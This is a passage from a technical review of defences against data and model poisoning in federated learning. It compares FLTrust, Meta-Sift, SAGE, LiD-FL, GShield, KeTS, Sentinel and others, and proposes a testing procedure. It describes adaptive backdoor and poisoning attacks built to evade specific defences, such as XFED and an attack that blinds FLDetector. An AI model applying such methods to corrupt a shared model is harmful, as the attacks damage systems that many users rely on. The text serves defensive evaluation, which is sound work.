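6. It randomly crops, rotates, flips and blurs each image, averages the weights from all the pairs, and keeps the images with the highest average in each class.

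Anyone implementing the paper's method should check the sign in step 3. The printed formula subtracts the gradient, which would lower the held-out loss instead of raising it.

On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images in about 500 seconds on a graphics processor, and none were poisoned under any of the 12 attacks. It did equally well on three ten-class subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. I-BAU reduced the backdoor's success rate to 10.7% using trusted images chosen by Meta-Sift, and to 12.6% using randomly chosen clean images. In eight of the 12 attacks, though, only one class contained poison, so only 100 of the selected images in each run could have been poisoned.

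Precision falls as the method selects more images. Zeng and colleagues consider it reliable for about 5% of the data, so a server that wants 100 trusted examples would need a pool of at least 2,000. Even at that size, training a good enough classifier could be difficult.

Meta-Sift may also select an unrepresentative set of images. Unusual clean images, such as those showing a rare style of handwriting, have high losses when the method holds them out, just as poisoned ones do. Zeng and colleagues suspect that it picks more consistent images than random selection would. They see this as an advantage for removing backdoors, but it could lead FLTrust to give low scores to honest clients with unusual data. A server that uses Meta-Sift should therefore check that the selected images still represent every client group.

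### Attacks on Meta-Sift

Zeng and colleagues tested their own method, Meta-Sift, against attackers who knew how it worked and had all the data. In one attack, the attackers altered the poisoned images so that a classifier trained on clean data would have a low loss on them. In another, they trained Meta-Sift's networks themselves and altered the poisoned images so that these networks would give them high weights. The first attack raised the weights of the poisoned images, but the 1,000 images that Meta-Sift chose were all clean in both cases. The second attack probably failed because the defender trained new networks on the altered data. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether a practical attack could succeed.

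Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, give some reason for caution about Meta-Sift. They used it in reverse, to discard the 1,000 lowest-ranked images from a set of 50,000 that included 500 poisoned ones. The poisoned images had correct labels, and the attacks aimed to make the model misclassify one particular test image. On average, this removed between 24 and 105 of the poisoned images, depending on the attack. Random selection would have removed 10, so the ranking was better than chance, but it still left an average of at least 395 poisoned images in the dataset. The test doesn't show whether any of these were among the 1,000 highest-ranked images, which are the ones a server would actually use.

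### SAGE: learning from known poison

Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, uses a few examples that an expert has confirmed as poisoned and some confirmed as clean. On CIFAR-10, it needed 20 clean images, two from each class, and two poisoned ones.

So few examples cannot train a detector, so the method first learns on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, to turn images into lists of 256 numbers such that images of the same class get similar lists. It then compares each unchecked image *i* with the confirmed images and estimates the probability that it is poisoned:

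$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

Here *sᵢⱼ* is the cosine similarity between the lists for images *i* and *j*, and *gⱼ* is 1 if the confirmed image *j* is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The scale τ sets how much more weight the closest images get. SAGE removes images whose estimate is at least 0.5.

Because there are ten times as many clean examples as poisoned ones, an image must be clearly closer to the poisoned examples before SAGE removes it. If the image is equally similar to every clean example and equally similar to every poisoned one, its similarity to the poisoned examples must be higher by at least ln(10)/τ. The paper reports a learned τ of about 13 in one place and 3.5 in another for what appears to be the same setup. The required gap is 0.18 with the first value and 0.65 with the second, so a server's operator would have to test the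 value of τ.

In every CIFAR-10 test of attacks on single images, SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images, and at most 5% of the attacks then succeeded. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean, but it removed at most 2% of the data in total. On Tiny ImageNet, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images. It was also less effective against four backdoor attacks that left labels unchanged, whose success rates fell from 90–94% to between 13% and 46%.

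Han and colleagues designed SAGE to clean training data, but a server could also use it to clean a pool of data before drawing its trusted examples. In the CIFAR-10 tests, this would raise the chance that 100 random images are all clean from 37% to at least 96%. On Tiny ImageNet, where the poison was rarer, the chance would rise from 78% to 88%.

The hard part is finding the first two poisoned images. If 1% of the pool is poisoned, an expert has to examine about 200 images on average to find two, and recognise changes that most inspectors miss. The clean examples must also cover all the classes. With a random mix of classes, SAGE needed about five poisoned examples instead of two, and it wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200 images instead of about 200.

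SAGE also assumes that the examples confirmed as clean really are clean. Han and colleagues did not test what happens if one is not, or what happens if attackers adapt to the method, for example by making their poisoned images less alike. If the pool contains poison from two different attacks, examples of one may not help to find the other.

If a server needs only 100 trusted examples, it may be simpler to have the expert examine them all directly. SAGE makes more sense if an earlier incident has produced confirmed poison, or if the server needs a much larger trusted dataset.

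### A checking procedure

Inspectors and filters can both miss subtle changes to an input, so the most important check is where each example came from. The server's operator should record who produced each example and how it reached the server, and leave out any with an unknown history. Limiting each person's contribution also helps. If nobody supplies more than two of the 100 examples, one dishonest contributor can poison at most 2% of them. The operator should also remove duplicates, as Xiao and colleagues recommend, so that copies do not give an example extra influence.

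Two people should then label each example without seeing its existing label or each other's answers, and the operator should drop any example whose three labels don't all match. If each person misses 11% of the wrongly labelled examples and their mistakes are independent, about 1% of those examples will get through. In practice both people will often miss the same examples, so the true figure will be higher.

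Some fields have independent tools for checking trusted data. *CELEST* (2022) describes a federated system for detecting cyber threats in which clients can send small trusted datasets to the server. The server can check them with VirusTotal, a public service that scans files and web addresses for malware. Xiao and colleagues also filter their pool for outliers and likely label errors. This can catch honest mistakes, but the results above show that an outlier filter can favour poisoned examples.

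An insider can bypass all these checks by changing the dataset afterwards. The people who collect examples should therefore not be able to edit the stored dataset, and every change should need a second person's approval. The server can also store a cryptographic hash of the dataset, a short fingerprint that changes if any example does, and check the dataset against it before each round. The hash must be stored where people with access to the dataset cannot alter it. Few people should be able to read the examples, since an insider could leak them to attackers.

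Another option is to keep the dataset outside the organisation. *FL-OA* (2026) describes an earlier design, FL-Auditor, in which a third party holds the trusted dataset and helps the server check updates. This protects against the server's staff but creates the same risk at the third party. The third party's data may also differ from the clients' data.

Finally, the operator can split the trusted dataset into two halves with the same mix of classes and groups, compute a reference update from each, and compare the clients' trust scores under the two updates. In the earlier FLTrust example, the malicious clients would score 0 with the clean half and about 0.7 with the 50-example half that contains the poisoned example. If a group of clients repeatedly scores much higher with one half, the operator can repeat the test on that half, and keep splitting until one suspicious example remains. This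 takes about seven splits for 100 examples. Real scores are noisy, so each comparison should use averages over many rounds.

Comparing random halves of the trusted dataset will not reveal poison that is spread evenly between them. It is better for two separate teams to collect one half each. An insider on one team can then poison only that team's half, so the comparison should still show a difference however many bad examples the insider adds. The papers above did not test this check, so an operator should first try it with deliberately poisoned examples to see how large a difference they cause.

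Removing a poisoned example does not undo its effect on the model. The operator should save the model regularly and record which trusted examples the server used in each round, so that training can restart from a version saved before the server first used the poisoned example.

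## Testing the defence against attackers who know of it

Even with a clean, representative trusted dataset, a defence may fail against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of that defence. Most of the attacks described so far target other rules, such as Krum or the trimmed mean, or no rule in particular, so withstanding them does not show that a defence would withstand an adaptive attack.

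### What an attacker of FLTrust aims for

FLTrust gives a high trust score to an update that agrees closely with the reference update, but such an update does little harm because it moves the model in roughly the right direction. The most harmful update would point the opposite way, and FLTrust gives it no weight. An attacker therefore looks for updates that agree with the reference update enough to keep some weight but otherwise pull the model off course.

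Cao and colleagues searched for such updates by applying the general method behind the Krum and Trim attacks to FLTrust's rule. The malicious clients choose their updates together in each round and know far more than a real attacker normally would, including the reference update.

FLTrust withstood this attack when 20% of clients were malicious. Cao and colleagues then increased that share and reported how far FLTrust's error stayed similar to that of FedAvg without an attack:

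| Dataset | Malicious share tolerated |
|---|---|
| MNIST, similar client data | over 60% |
| MNIST, differing client data | over 40% |
| Fashion-MNIST | up to 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | up to 60% |
| Human activity | up to 40% |
| CH-MNIST (tissue images) | over 40% |

The paper does not say how close an error has to be to count as similar. It also gives two figures for MNIST with differing client data, "over 40%" here and up to 90% elsewhere. The lower figure is safer to plan with. Tolerance is lowest on the human activity data, the only dataset in which each client is a real person.

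### Why a failed attack proves little

These results seem to conflict with the proof that an attacker who controls half the clients and knows the trusted data can cancel everything the honest clients contribute. On MNIST, training on the 100 trusted images alone gave an error of 21%, but FLTrust's error was only 4% when 60% of clients were malicious and clients had similar data.

The test result is consistent with the proof, because the proof concerns the best possible attack and the test used one particular attack. The gap between 4% and 21% shows how much of the attacker's knowledge that attack left unused. The proof does not apply when fewer than half the clients are malicious, and a good result in that case may reflect real robustness.

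Other results also suggest that the attack was far from the best possible. Its search starts from the Trim attack, and with balanced trusted data and 20% malicious clients, it did the same damage as the Trim attack on all six datasets, to the nearest percentage point. In each round, the search tests about 100 random changes per malicious client, very few for a model with more than 100,000 parameters. It also optimises only one round ahead. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

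The attack that does the most damage to a rule may be one designed for a different rule. On MNIST, with data that differed between clients, the Trim attack, which targets the median and the trimmed mean, raised the median's error to 43%. The attack designed for FLTrust raised the median's error to 90%.

Still, when the trusted data were biased, the adaptive attack raised FLTrust's error far more than the other attacks did. On the tissue images with a bias probability of 0.6, no other attack raised the error above 20%, but the adaptive attack raised it to 89%. On the activity data with a bias probability of 0.8, the other attacks raised it to at most 14%, and the adaptive attack raised it to 48%. An operator who had tested these trusted datasets only with standard attacks would have wrongly concluded that they were good enough.

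### Attackers who do not coordinate

Many attacks assume that malicious clients share information and coordinate their updates. *XFED* questions whether this is realistic. To control 20% of a system with a million phones, an attacker would need 200,000 devices, and constant communication among them could expose the attacker. Malware that acts independently on each phone would be harder to notice.

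In the XFED attack, each malicious client knows only its own data and the models the server has sent it, and does not know which defence the server uses. It estimates how much honest updates normally vary from past changes in the shared model, then shifts its own honest update in a harmful direction by only about that much. The malicious clients' updates can still reinforce one another because the clients all run the same software with the same goal.

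The tests covered six datasets, with 20% of clients malicious. The table gives the percentage points of accuracy that each rule lost to the stronger version of the attack. FLAME is a defence that filters updates by direction, limits their length and adds noise. The last column gives FLTrust's loss under whichever of the tested attacks hurt it most:

| Dataset | FedAvg | Median | Multi-Krum | FLAME | FLTrust | FLTrust, worst attack |
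|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 67.5 | 36.3 | 17.5 | 52.9 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| MNIST | 81.4 | 12.2 | 12.5 | 79.2 | 7.4 | 8.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 55.3 | 18.3 | 9.9 | 67.5 | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.5 | 26.1 | 21.9 | 67.5 | 8.8 | 9.4 |
| Human activity | 60.1 | 12.2 | 10.5 | 56.2 | 1.8 | 10.1 |
| EMNIST, 50,000 clients | 60.9 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 68.0 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

The paper counts eight defences as broken, including the three in the table other than FLTrust. Some did worse than FedAvg, which has no protection. On MNIST, having 5% of clients malicious was enough to break five of the eight. FLTrust was not broken, although its advantage over Multi-Krum on MNIST was only about five points.

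The attacks also harmed FLTrust. On each dataset, at least one attack lowered its performance by 7 to 10 points, and five different attacks produced the six worst results. A tester therefore cannot know in advance which attack will be the strongest.

FLTrust also had favourable conditions. Its 100 trusted examples came from the training data, at most 30% of clients were malicious, and none of the attackers adapted to it. With biased trusted data, its losses on Purchase nearly doubled.

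The results also vary a lot between runs. In one experiment on MNIST, the researchers varied how many past models each malicious client remembers and found that this made little difference to the attack. Yet FLTrust's loss ranged from 1.8 to 7.5 points across nine values, with no clear trend. Most of that range is probably chance, so a single run is not enough to tell whether FLTrust loses two points to this attack or seven.

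### Test conditions that flatter a defence

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviews how 50 papers from leading venues tested their defences. It then measures how much the test conditions matter, using three defences that need no trusted data, including the trimmed mean. Its figures therefore do not measure FLTrust's robustness, but the same conditions affect tests of any defence.

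About 30% of the papers used only MNIST. With 20% of clients malicious and several local training steps per round, an attack on the trimmed mean lowered accuracy by one or two points on MNIST and by up to 50 on CIFAR-10. A good result on MNIST may therefore be due more to the easy dataset than to the defence.

**Artificial splits of the data.** In about half the papers, all clients had similar data. Other researchers, including Cao and colleagues in most of their FLTrust tests, sorted clients into one group per class and gave each group extra examples of its class. Except at the most extreme settings, every client has examples of every class, and clients in the same group have nearly identical mixes of classes. Khan and colleagues show that a Dirichlet split is closer to real data, because clients differ in both the number of examples and the classes they hold.

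The choice of split matters most when clients' data differ a lot. When the trimmed mean was attacked on Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell from 84% in the most even setting tested to 75% in the most uneven with the group split, but from 80% to 59% with the Dirichlet split.

About 40% of the papers had clients take a single step per round, as Cao and colleagues did. Training then takes many rounds, which gives attackers more time. On MNIST, an attack reduced accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 single-step rounds. When clients took several local steps per round, training took 50 rounds and the same attack reduced accuracy only from 98% to 96%. Single-step training can therefore make an attack look more dangerous than it would be in practice, and a defence look more useful.

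About 40% of the papers relied on simple attacks such as random noise or flipped labels. To show the risk of relying on such attacks, Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector, which predicts each client's next update from its past ones and removes clients that deviate too far. On MNIST, FLDetector identified every client correctly when the malicious clients only altered their data. Khan and colleagues then designed an attack specifically against FLDetector. With single-step training and 20% of clients malicious, FLDetector missed all the malicious clients and removed 45% of the honest ones.

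Overall accuracy can hide poor results for individual clients, which only 4% of the papers reported. It can also hide poor results for rare classes. Khan and colleagues made one CIFAR-10 class ten times as common as the others in training and attacked the trimmed mean. Overall accuracy was 48%, but the average of the ten classes' accuracies was 27%.

Only 24% of the papers simulated systems with very many clients, of which a few take part in each round. On a language task with about 300,000 clients, an attack by fewer than 2% of them had no effect even when the server used plain averaging. Khan and colleagues consider it impractical for an attacker to control 20% of such a population. *XFED* argues that undefended averaging is not safe in practice, because malware could spread to many phones. The share of malicious clients to test therefore depends on how easily an attacker could infect or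 register clients in the system being defended.

### How FLTrust does across settings

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues avoids several of these problems. It covers two training methods and includes both client data that is similar across clients and data that differs between them under a Dirichlet split. FLTrust still came first on average under update poisoning, so its success does not depend on the group split used in the original FLTrust tests.

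FLTrust was not the best defence in every setting. On CIFAR-10 with several local steps per round, its average accuracy was 72.7% when clients' data were similar and 70.8% when they differed. DnC, an outlier filter that uses no trusted data, averaged 76.5% and 75.4%.

FLTrust's weakness against data poisoning, mostly backdoors, was more consistent. On CIFAR-10, the average success rate of these attacks against it was between 45% and 49% in all four combinations of training method and data distribution. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues also compared four leading defences as they raised the share of malicious clients from 10% to 48%, and the success of data poisoning rose most under FLTrust and DnC.

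The benchmark is a limited test of FLTrust because none of its attacks targets FLTrust, and some were weaker than they could have been. For example, the attack that slightly shifts the honest mean did little damage on CIFAR-10 because the standard formula made the shift too small. Zhang and colleagues note that the attack needs manual tuning, which a determined attacker would do.

The published figures are also averages over attacks, whereas a real attacker can choose the one that works best. If a defence kept 98% accuracy under seven attacks and fell to 10% under an eighth, its average would be 87%. FLTrust's average on MNIST, with single-step training and differing client data, is 88%, which could reflect a small loss under every attack or a large loss under one.

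Zhang and colleagues found that random noise and reversed updates were among the most damaging attacks on CIFAR-10. Their benchmark averages over 17 defences, many of which do not limit the size of an update, so simple attacks can do great damage. The result therefore need not conflict with Khan and colleagues' warning about simple attacks. A test needs both simple and subtle attacks, because a defence that stops the simple ones may still fail against the subtle ones.

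### A test plan with pass marks

None of these papers sets a standard that a defence must meet before use. The thresholds below are reasonable starting points, but an operator should tighten them if the model's errors could hurt people.

| Test | Set-up | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted data alone | Train one model on the trusted data without clients, one with FedAvg, and one with the defence, all without an attack | The defence achieves at least 90% of FedAvg's gain over the trusted data alone |
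| Attacker who knows the rule | The attacker estimates the reference update from its own data; include standard attacks too | Accuracy at most 5 points below FedAvg without an attack |
| Attacker who also knows the trusted data | The attacker has the reference update and all honest updates | With fewer than half the clients malicious, at most 5 points below FedAvg without an attack; otherwise, no worse than the trusted data alone |
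| Backdoors | Use some attacks that enlarge updates and some that do not | Attack success at most 5 points higher than without an attack |
| Biased trusted data | Double the estimated mismatch, then separately leave out one client group; repeat the attacks | The same marks as above |
| Long training | Train for twice the planned number of rounds | Neither error nor attack success rises in the last quarter |
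| Repeated runs | Redraw the trusted data, the malicious clients and the starting model each time | All of 14 runs pass |

The operator should test with data from real clients where possible and otherwise with a Dirichlet split. The defence should meet its accuracy targets overall and for each class and client group, under the worst attack rather than on average across attacks. The share of malicious clients should be the highest that could plausibly occur in a single round, which may be half or more if the server samples only a few clients at a time.

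On MNIST, with data that differed between clients, training on the trusted images alone gave 79% accuracy and FedAvg without an attack gave 96%. The defence would therefore need about 94% to pass, and FLTrust reached 95%. If training on the trusted data alone is nearly as accurate as FedAvg, the operator can avoid poisoning by clients by training without them.

FLTrust lost no more than 5 points to adaptive attacks in its own tests with 20% malicious clients. In the *XFED* tests, it lost more than 5 points to at least one attack on every dataset in the table, although the attackers did not know which defence they faced.

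The operator also has to check that the attack is strong enough for the test to be informative. An adaptive attack should do at least as much damage as any standard one, and more search time should not increase the damage. For FLTrust, the proof provides another check. With half the clients malicious and the trusted data known, a good attack should bring accuracy down to about the level of the trusted data alone. If accuracy stays much higher, the operator needs to strengthen the attack before the defence can pass.

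**Backdoors and long training.** FLTrust would pass this test against the Scaling attack but clearly fail it against the benchmark's data poisoning on CIFAR-10. A low rate at the end of training is not enough if the rate is still rising, as it was in the sketch experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis. A backdoor can grow slowly in a product that keeps learning from its users, so the operator should repeat this test whenever training continues beyond the tested number of rounds.

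A defence that fails in one run out of five has a 33% chance of passing five runs in a row, but only a 4% chance of passing 14. Redrawing the trusted dataset between runs matters most, because the server will use only one in practice, and it could be an unlucky draw.

Running every attack 14 times would take a lot of computation. The operator can run the baseline first, then each attack once, and repeat only the attacks that came closest to defeating the defence. If the defence clearly fails at any point, no more runs are needed until the operator has changed the defence or its trusted data.

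## Defences that do without trusted data

A server that cannot obtain trusted data, or whose trusted data fail the tests above, must either assume that most clients are honest or find another source of information about them. Five methods published in 2025 each take a different approach.

### LiD-FL: keeping a list of models

LiD-FL, by Liu and colleagues, applies list-decodable learning to federated learning. Instead of one model, the server keeps a short list of models, at least one of which should be good. Each round works as follows:

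1. The server picks one model from the list and one client, both at random.
2. The client trains the model on its own data and returns the update.
3. The server adds the updated model to the list and keeps the old version too.
4. Every client tests all the candidates on examples it has set aside and votes for the one with the lowest loss.
5. The server drops the candidate with the fewest votes.

Malicious clients can return a ruined model in step 2 and vote for anything in step 4, but they cannot make the server drop a good model if the honest clients all vote for it. Suppose 40% of the clients are honest and the list holds two models, so each vote has three candidates. The good model gets at least 40% of the votes. The other two share at most 60%, so one of them gets 30% or less, and the server drops that one. In general, the list needs at least ⌊1/γ⌋ models, where γ is the honest share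 of clients, so the server has to know a lower limit on γ.

At the end, each client tests the listed models and uses the one that works best on its own data. The server can't choose one final model itself because it has no data, and it can't rely on a simple vote because a malicious majority would win. This is a problem if the server has to supply a model to new users who have no data yet, but a handful of trusted examples would solve it.

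Training is slow because a round is certain to help only if the server picks the best model and an honest client. The chance of this is γ/*q*, which is 20% when 60% of clients are malicious and 4% when 80% are. The server also sends every candidate to every client in each round, which was manageable with the 35 clients in the tests but would not be with a million phones.

Liu and colleagues tested LiD-FL against six attacks on the FEMNIST handwriting dataset. With 60% of clients malicious, a neural network trained with LiD-FL reached at least 71% accuracy under every attack, while the plain average, the median and two other rules each fell to 1% or less under at least one attack. On CIFAR-10, LiD-FL reached only 50–53%. The other four rules reached 57–63% on that dataset when the malicious clients sent random noise, which does little harm to an average. Learning from one client at a time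 therefore lowers accuracy considerably.

The results with 80% malicious clients are less certain. For the neural network, the published figures for three of the four other rules are identical to those at 60%, including the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error. The figures differ for a simpler model, which reached at least 55% with 60% malicious clients and 49% with 80%.

The convergence proof assumes strong convexity and similar client data. It also underestimates the number of clients needed for the vote because one step omits a square. Suppose 60% of clients are malicious, each honest client's loss estimate is accurate 99% of the time, and the server wants a 95% chance that no vote fails in 1,500 rounds. The published formula gives a minimum of 94 clients, but the corrected formula gives nearly 700.

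Honest clients can also split their votes when their data differ. Suppose model A works fairly well for everyone, while B and C each work very well for half of the honest clients and badly for the rest. Nobody votes for A, so the server drops it, even without an attack.

LiD-FL offers no real protection against backdoors, and none of the six attacks planted one. The honest clients' vote misses backdoors for the same reason that Zeno's loss test does. A backdoor also enters at full strength because the server does not average a client's model with others.

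### GShield: learning from an attack-free start

Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, assume that no client attacks during the first few rounds. In this safe phase, the server measures how similar the clients' gradients for the model's last layer are to one another. It sorts the clients into two clusters, treats the denser one as normal, and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the similarities in that cluster. After the safe phase, it accepts a client with similarity score *s* only if

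$$\frac{|s - \mu|}{\sigma} \le z$$

where *z* is a threshold. If μ is 0.6, σ is 0.1 and *z* is 2, the server accepts scores between 0.4 and 0.8.

The tests used 50 clients with differing data, half of whom took part in each round. Up to 25% of the clients relabelled one class as another. The table shows the share of examples from the attacked class that the final model still recognised when 25% of clients were malicious. The other rules are Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and FLAME, and they had the same attack-free start:

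| Dataset | GShield, 5 safe rounds | Best other rule | GShield, 15 safe rounds | Best other rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020 (network traffic) | 77% | 0.2% | 62% | 2% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (network traffic) | 84% | 60% | 91% | 58% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92% | 89% | 94% | 94% |
| EMNIST digits | 98% | 87% | 88% | 87% |

With 15 safe rounds, GShield's advantage was large on network traffic but small or absent on images. Its results got worse on two of the four datasets when the safe phase was longer, even though a longer phase should give the server a better picture of honest behaviour.

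One likely reason is that honest clients' gradients become noisier and less similar to one another as the model improves. If honest scores in the example fall to 0.3, the server rejects all the honest clients. Sameera K. M. and colleagues leave updating the profile during training to future work, along with backdoors and attackers that adapt or cooperate.

The safe phase is hard to guarantee. If attackers take part from the start, GShield may learn to treat their behaviour as normal. SafeFL also depends on early rounds, but it requires only that most clients be honest in those rounds. A server can be confident that this phase is safe if it admits only clients it knows, such as company phones. But if those clients keep taking part, the server could compare the others with them throughout training instead of relying on an old profile.

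### GeminiGuard: weights and activations

*Two Heads Are Better than One* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents GeminiGuard, which examines each client's model in two ways. First, the server clusters the models by their weights and by their distances and angles to the other models, and drops those far from every cluster. It then feeds about 50 examples of its own through each remaining model and records the activations, the values that the hidden layers compute. A model whose activations resemble those of the other models gets a high trust score, and the server weights the models by these scores.

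GeminiGuard needs some data at the server, but its requirements are much looser than FLTrust's. The examples don't need labels and can come from a different dataset. When Lyu and colleagues replaced tweets with film reviews, or images of clothes with images of Japanese characters, the success rate of a backdoor attack rose by at most about 0.3 percentage points. They did not test the defence with poisoned examples at the server.

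The method also needs most of the sampled clients to be honest, because it compares their models with one another. In the tests, 20 of 100 clients were malicious and the server sampled ten per round. At least half of such a sample is malicious in about one round in 40, so the sample occasionally lacked an honest majority even in these tests.

Lyu and colleagues also tested a backdoor attack designed to keep weights and activations close to those of honest models. GeminiGuard greatly reduced the attack's success rate. This is better evidence than there is for LiD-FL or GShield, although a stronger adaptive attack may exist.

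### KeTS: comparing clients with their own past

Honest clients with unusual data look like outliers in all the comparisons above. Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025) avoid this in *KeTS* by comparing each client's update with its previous one. They reason that an honest client's updates keep moving the model towards fitting the same data, whereas an attacker who recomputes the most harmful update each round changes direction erratically.

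Every client starts with a trust score *T* of 1. After each update *uₜ*, the server lowers the score:

$$T \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; T - \beta\left[(1 - \cos\theta) + \lVert u_t - u_{t-1} \rVert\right]\right)$$

Here θ is the angle between the client's last two updates, and β is 0.1 in the main tests. If the angle exceeds 90 degrees, the score immediately drops to zero. A client with a score of zero can never take part again. The server then looks for gaps in the distribution of scores and averages only the updates from the highest-scoring group.

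An attacker that behaves consistently passes this check. On Fashion-MNIST, when malicious clients always reversed their updates, KeTS reached only 30% accuracy, compared with 65% for FLTrust and 69% for Krum. Using KeTS as a first filter before the median gave 60%, about the same as the median alone. A second version, KeTSv2, also rejects updates that disagree with the recent direction of the shared model. It reached 73%, but it assumes that fewer than half the clients are malicious.

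Trust scores in KeTS also never rise. An honest client whose consecutive updates have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and are 0.1 apart loses 0.02 of its score per round and reaches zero after 50 rounds. The tests lasted between 30 and 80 rounds. In longer training, KeTS could gradually exclude honest clients, especially once their updates are mostly noise and often reverse direction by chance.

Finally, KeTS needs clients that return often under a fixed identity. If a phone takes part only once every few months, its previous update is a poor guide to what the next one should look like. An excluded attacker that can register again starts with a full score.

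### Sentinel: checking how clients trained

Sentinel, described in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), requires each client to prove that it ran the training program correctly, rather than judging the client's updates. The proof comes from a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that other software on the device cannot alter.

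The operator adds monitoring code to the training program. While the client trains, a recorder in the protected area logs which parts of the program run and in what order. It also tracks the training data, settings, weights, gradients and loss. It signs this record, the update and a one-time number from the server, so that a client cannot reuse an old report. The server checks that the program ran as expected and that nothing changed the data or weights improperly. It averages only the updates that pass.

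On Raspberry Pi computers, this increased training time by 9–20% and memory use by about 1% or less. The server took at most about 6 milliseconds to check a report. Sentinel does not need a majority of clients to be honest, because it checks each client separately.

However, a correct training run on false data still produces a poisoned update. The recorder can detect changes to the data after the program loads them, but the server cannot tell whether a photograph's label was right in the first place. A phone's owner could type poisoned text on the keyboard, and Sentinel would certify the resulting update. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that Sentinel does not directly defend against physical attacks, such as tampering with sensors or hardware. Clients whose devices lack a suitable processor cannot take part.

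### How FLTrust does in its rivals' tests

The papers on KeTS, GeminiGuard and Sentinel compare their methods with FLTrust, but the LiD-FL and GShield papers do not. In all three comparisons, the researchers proposing the rival method chose the attacks and set up FLTrust. Only Gangwal and colleagues, who proposed KeTS, explain where FLTrust's trusted data came from. *XFED* and other tests found that the mix of classes in those data matters a great deal, so the other two comparisons are hard to interpret.

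Gangwal and colleagues compared KeTS with FLTrust. They gave FLTrust favourable trusted data, a random sample of the clients' own examples with equal numbers from each class. With 20% of clients malicious, KeTS still did better under all six of the main attacks on four datasets. On MNIST, FLTrust needed more than 2,000 trusted examples to match KeTS.

This gap may be due more to slow training than to weak security. Even without an attack, FedAvg reached only 84% on MNIST after the test's 50 rounds, compared with 96% in the original FLTrust tests, so the models were far from fully trained. Each client held about 600 images and made five passes over them in batches of 200, which is 15 training steps. If the server made five passes over 100 images, it took only five steps, so its reference update was shorter. FLTrust shortens every client's update to that length, so the model would have learned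 more slowly. A larger trusted dataset would fix this by adding steps, but so would having the server take as many steps as the clients, as FLTrust's design requires.

**GeminiGuard.** The table shows backdoor success rates under FLTrust on Sentiment-140, a collection of positive and negative tweets, and on CIFAR-10. The ranges cover five attacks. The edge-case attack, shown separately, uses rare inputs instead of an added trigger:

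| Clients' data | Tweets, edge-case attack | Tweets, all five attacks | CIFAR-10, all five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 6% | 2–10% | 4–9% |
| Uneven classes (Dirichlet split) | 85% | 13–85% | 11–15% |
| One main class per group | 32% | 8–32% | 7–11% |
| Two classes per client | 48% | 42–60% | 13–19% |
| Different amounts of noise | 21% | 11–55% | 7–10% |
| Different amounts of data | 91% | 32–91% | 12–18% |

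GeminiGuard's rate never exceeded 1.2% in these tests. FLTrust's results on tweets suggest that differences in client data can seriously weaken it, but some details are puzzling. Sentiment-140 has only two classes, so giving each client two classes should change nothing, yet FLTrust's rate rose from at most 10% to at least 42%. Two of FLTrust's figures for tweets are also identical to its figures for the same attack on Fashion-MNIST.

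Most of FLTrust's rates on tweets are multiples of 1/120, which suggests that the test used only 120 targeted inputs. A single test of that size could not produce GeminiGuard's rate of 0.04% under the edge-case attack, so the researchers may not have measured the two methods in the same way. Even with only 120 inputs, a rise from 6% to 85% is far too large to be chance.

FLTrust did much better on CIFAR-10 here than in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, where backdoors and other data poisoning succeeded 45–49% of the time. Results can evidently vary more between test set-ups than between defences, so a single comparison is not enough to choose a defence.

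**Sentinel.** The next table gives the success rates of two backdoor attacks. One redirects the training program to malicious code, and the other replaces the client's honest update with a malicious one:

| Attack | Dataset | Clients' data | FedAvg | Trimmed mean | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected program | Fashion-MNIST | Similar | 8.4% | 43.9% | 39.6% |
| Redirected program | Fashion-MNIST | Differing | 18.4% | 55.0% | 49.5% |
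| Redirected program | CIFAR-10 | Similar | 25.9% | 35.7% | 1.7% |
| Redirected program | CIFAR-10 | Differing | 38.5% | 44.0% | 28.3% |
| Replaced update | Fashion-MNIST | Similar | 57.8% | 67.5% | 0.1% |
| Replaced update | Fashion-MNIST | Differing | 70.5% | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| Replaced update | CIFAR-10 | Similar | 55.3% | 54.8% | 5.3% |
| Replaced update | CIFAR-10 | Differing | 67.8% | 69.0% | 26.5% |

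FLTrust and the other older defences tested (Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean) all did worse than FedAvg in the first two rows. FLTrust had the lowest success rate of these five defences in all eight rows. The malicious updates in the first two rows may have been short, in which case FedAvg would give them little influence, whereas FLTrust would stretch them to the length of the reference update.

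Sentinel's own rate was zero in every row. That result is almost guaranteed once the server detects and excludes every malicious client, so it is evidence only about Sentinel's detection of these two attacks. The paper does not state what share of clients was malicious. At least one of its other figures looks wrong. Krum is listed at 88.5% on CIFAR-10 under an attack on overall accuracy, while no other method exceeded 69%.

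Not every competing method reports beating FLTrust. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) replaces the server's private trusted dataset with a public one, on which participants evaluate one another's models. With 20% of clients reversing their gradients on CIFAR-10, its method reached 72.6% accuracy and FLTrust reached 73.1%. This 0.5-point difference is effectively a tie, since the paper treats a 1.2-point gap elsewhere in the same test as inconclusive.

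### What each method assumes

| Method | What it trusts instead of a trusted dataset | Malicious share tolerated | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiD-FL | A known minimum share of honest clients, who vote using their own data | Over half, if the server knows the limit; tested up to 80% | Differing data split the honest vote; backdoors pass it |
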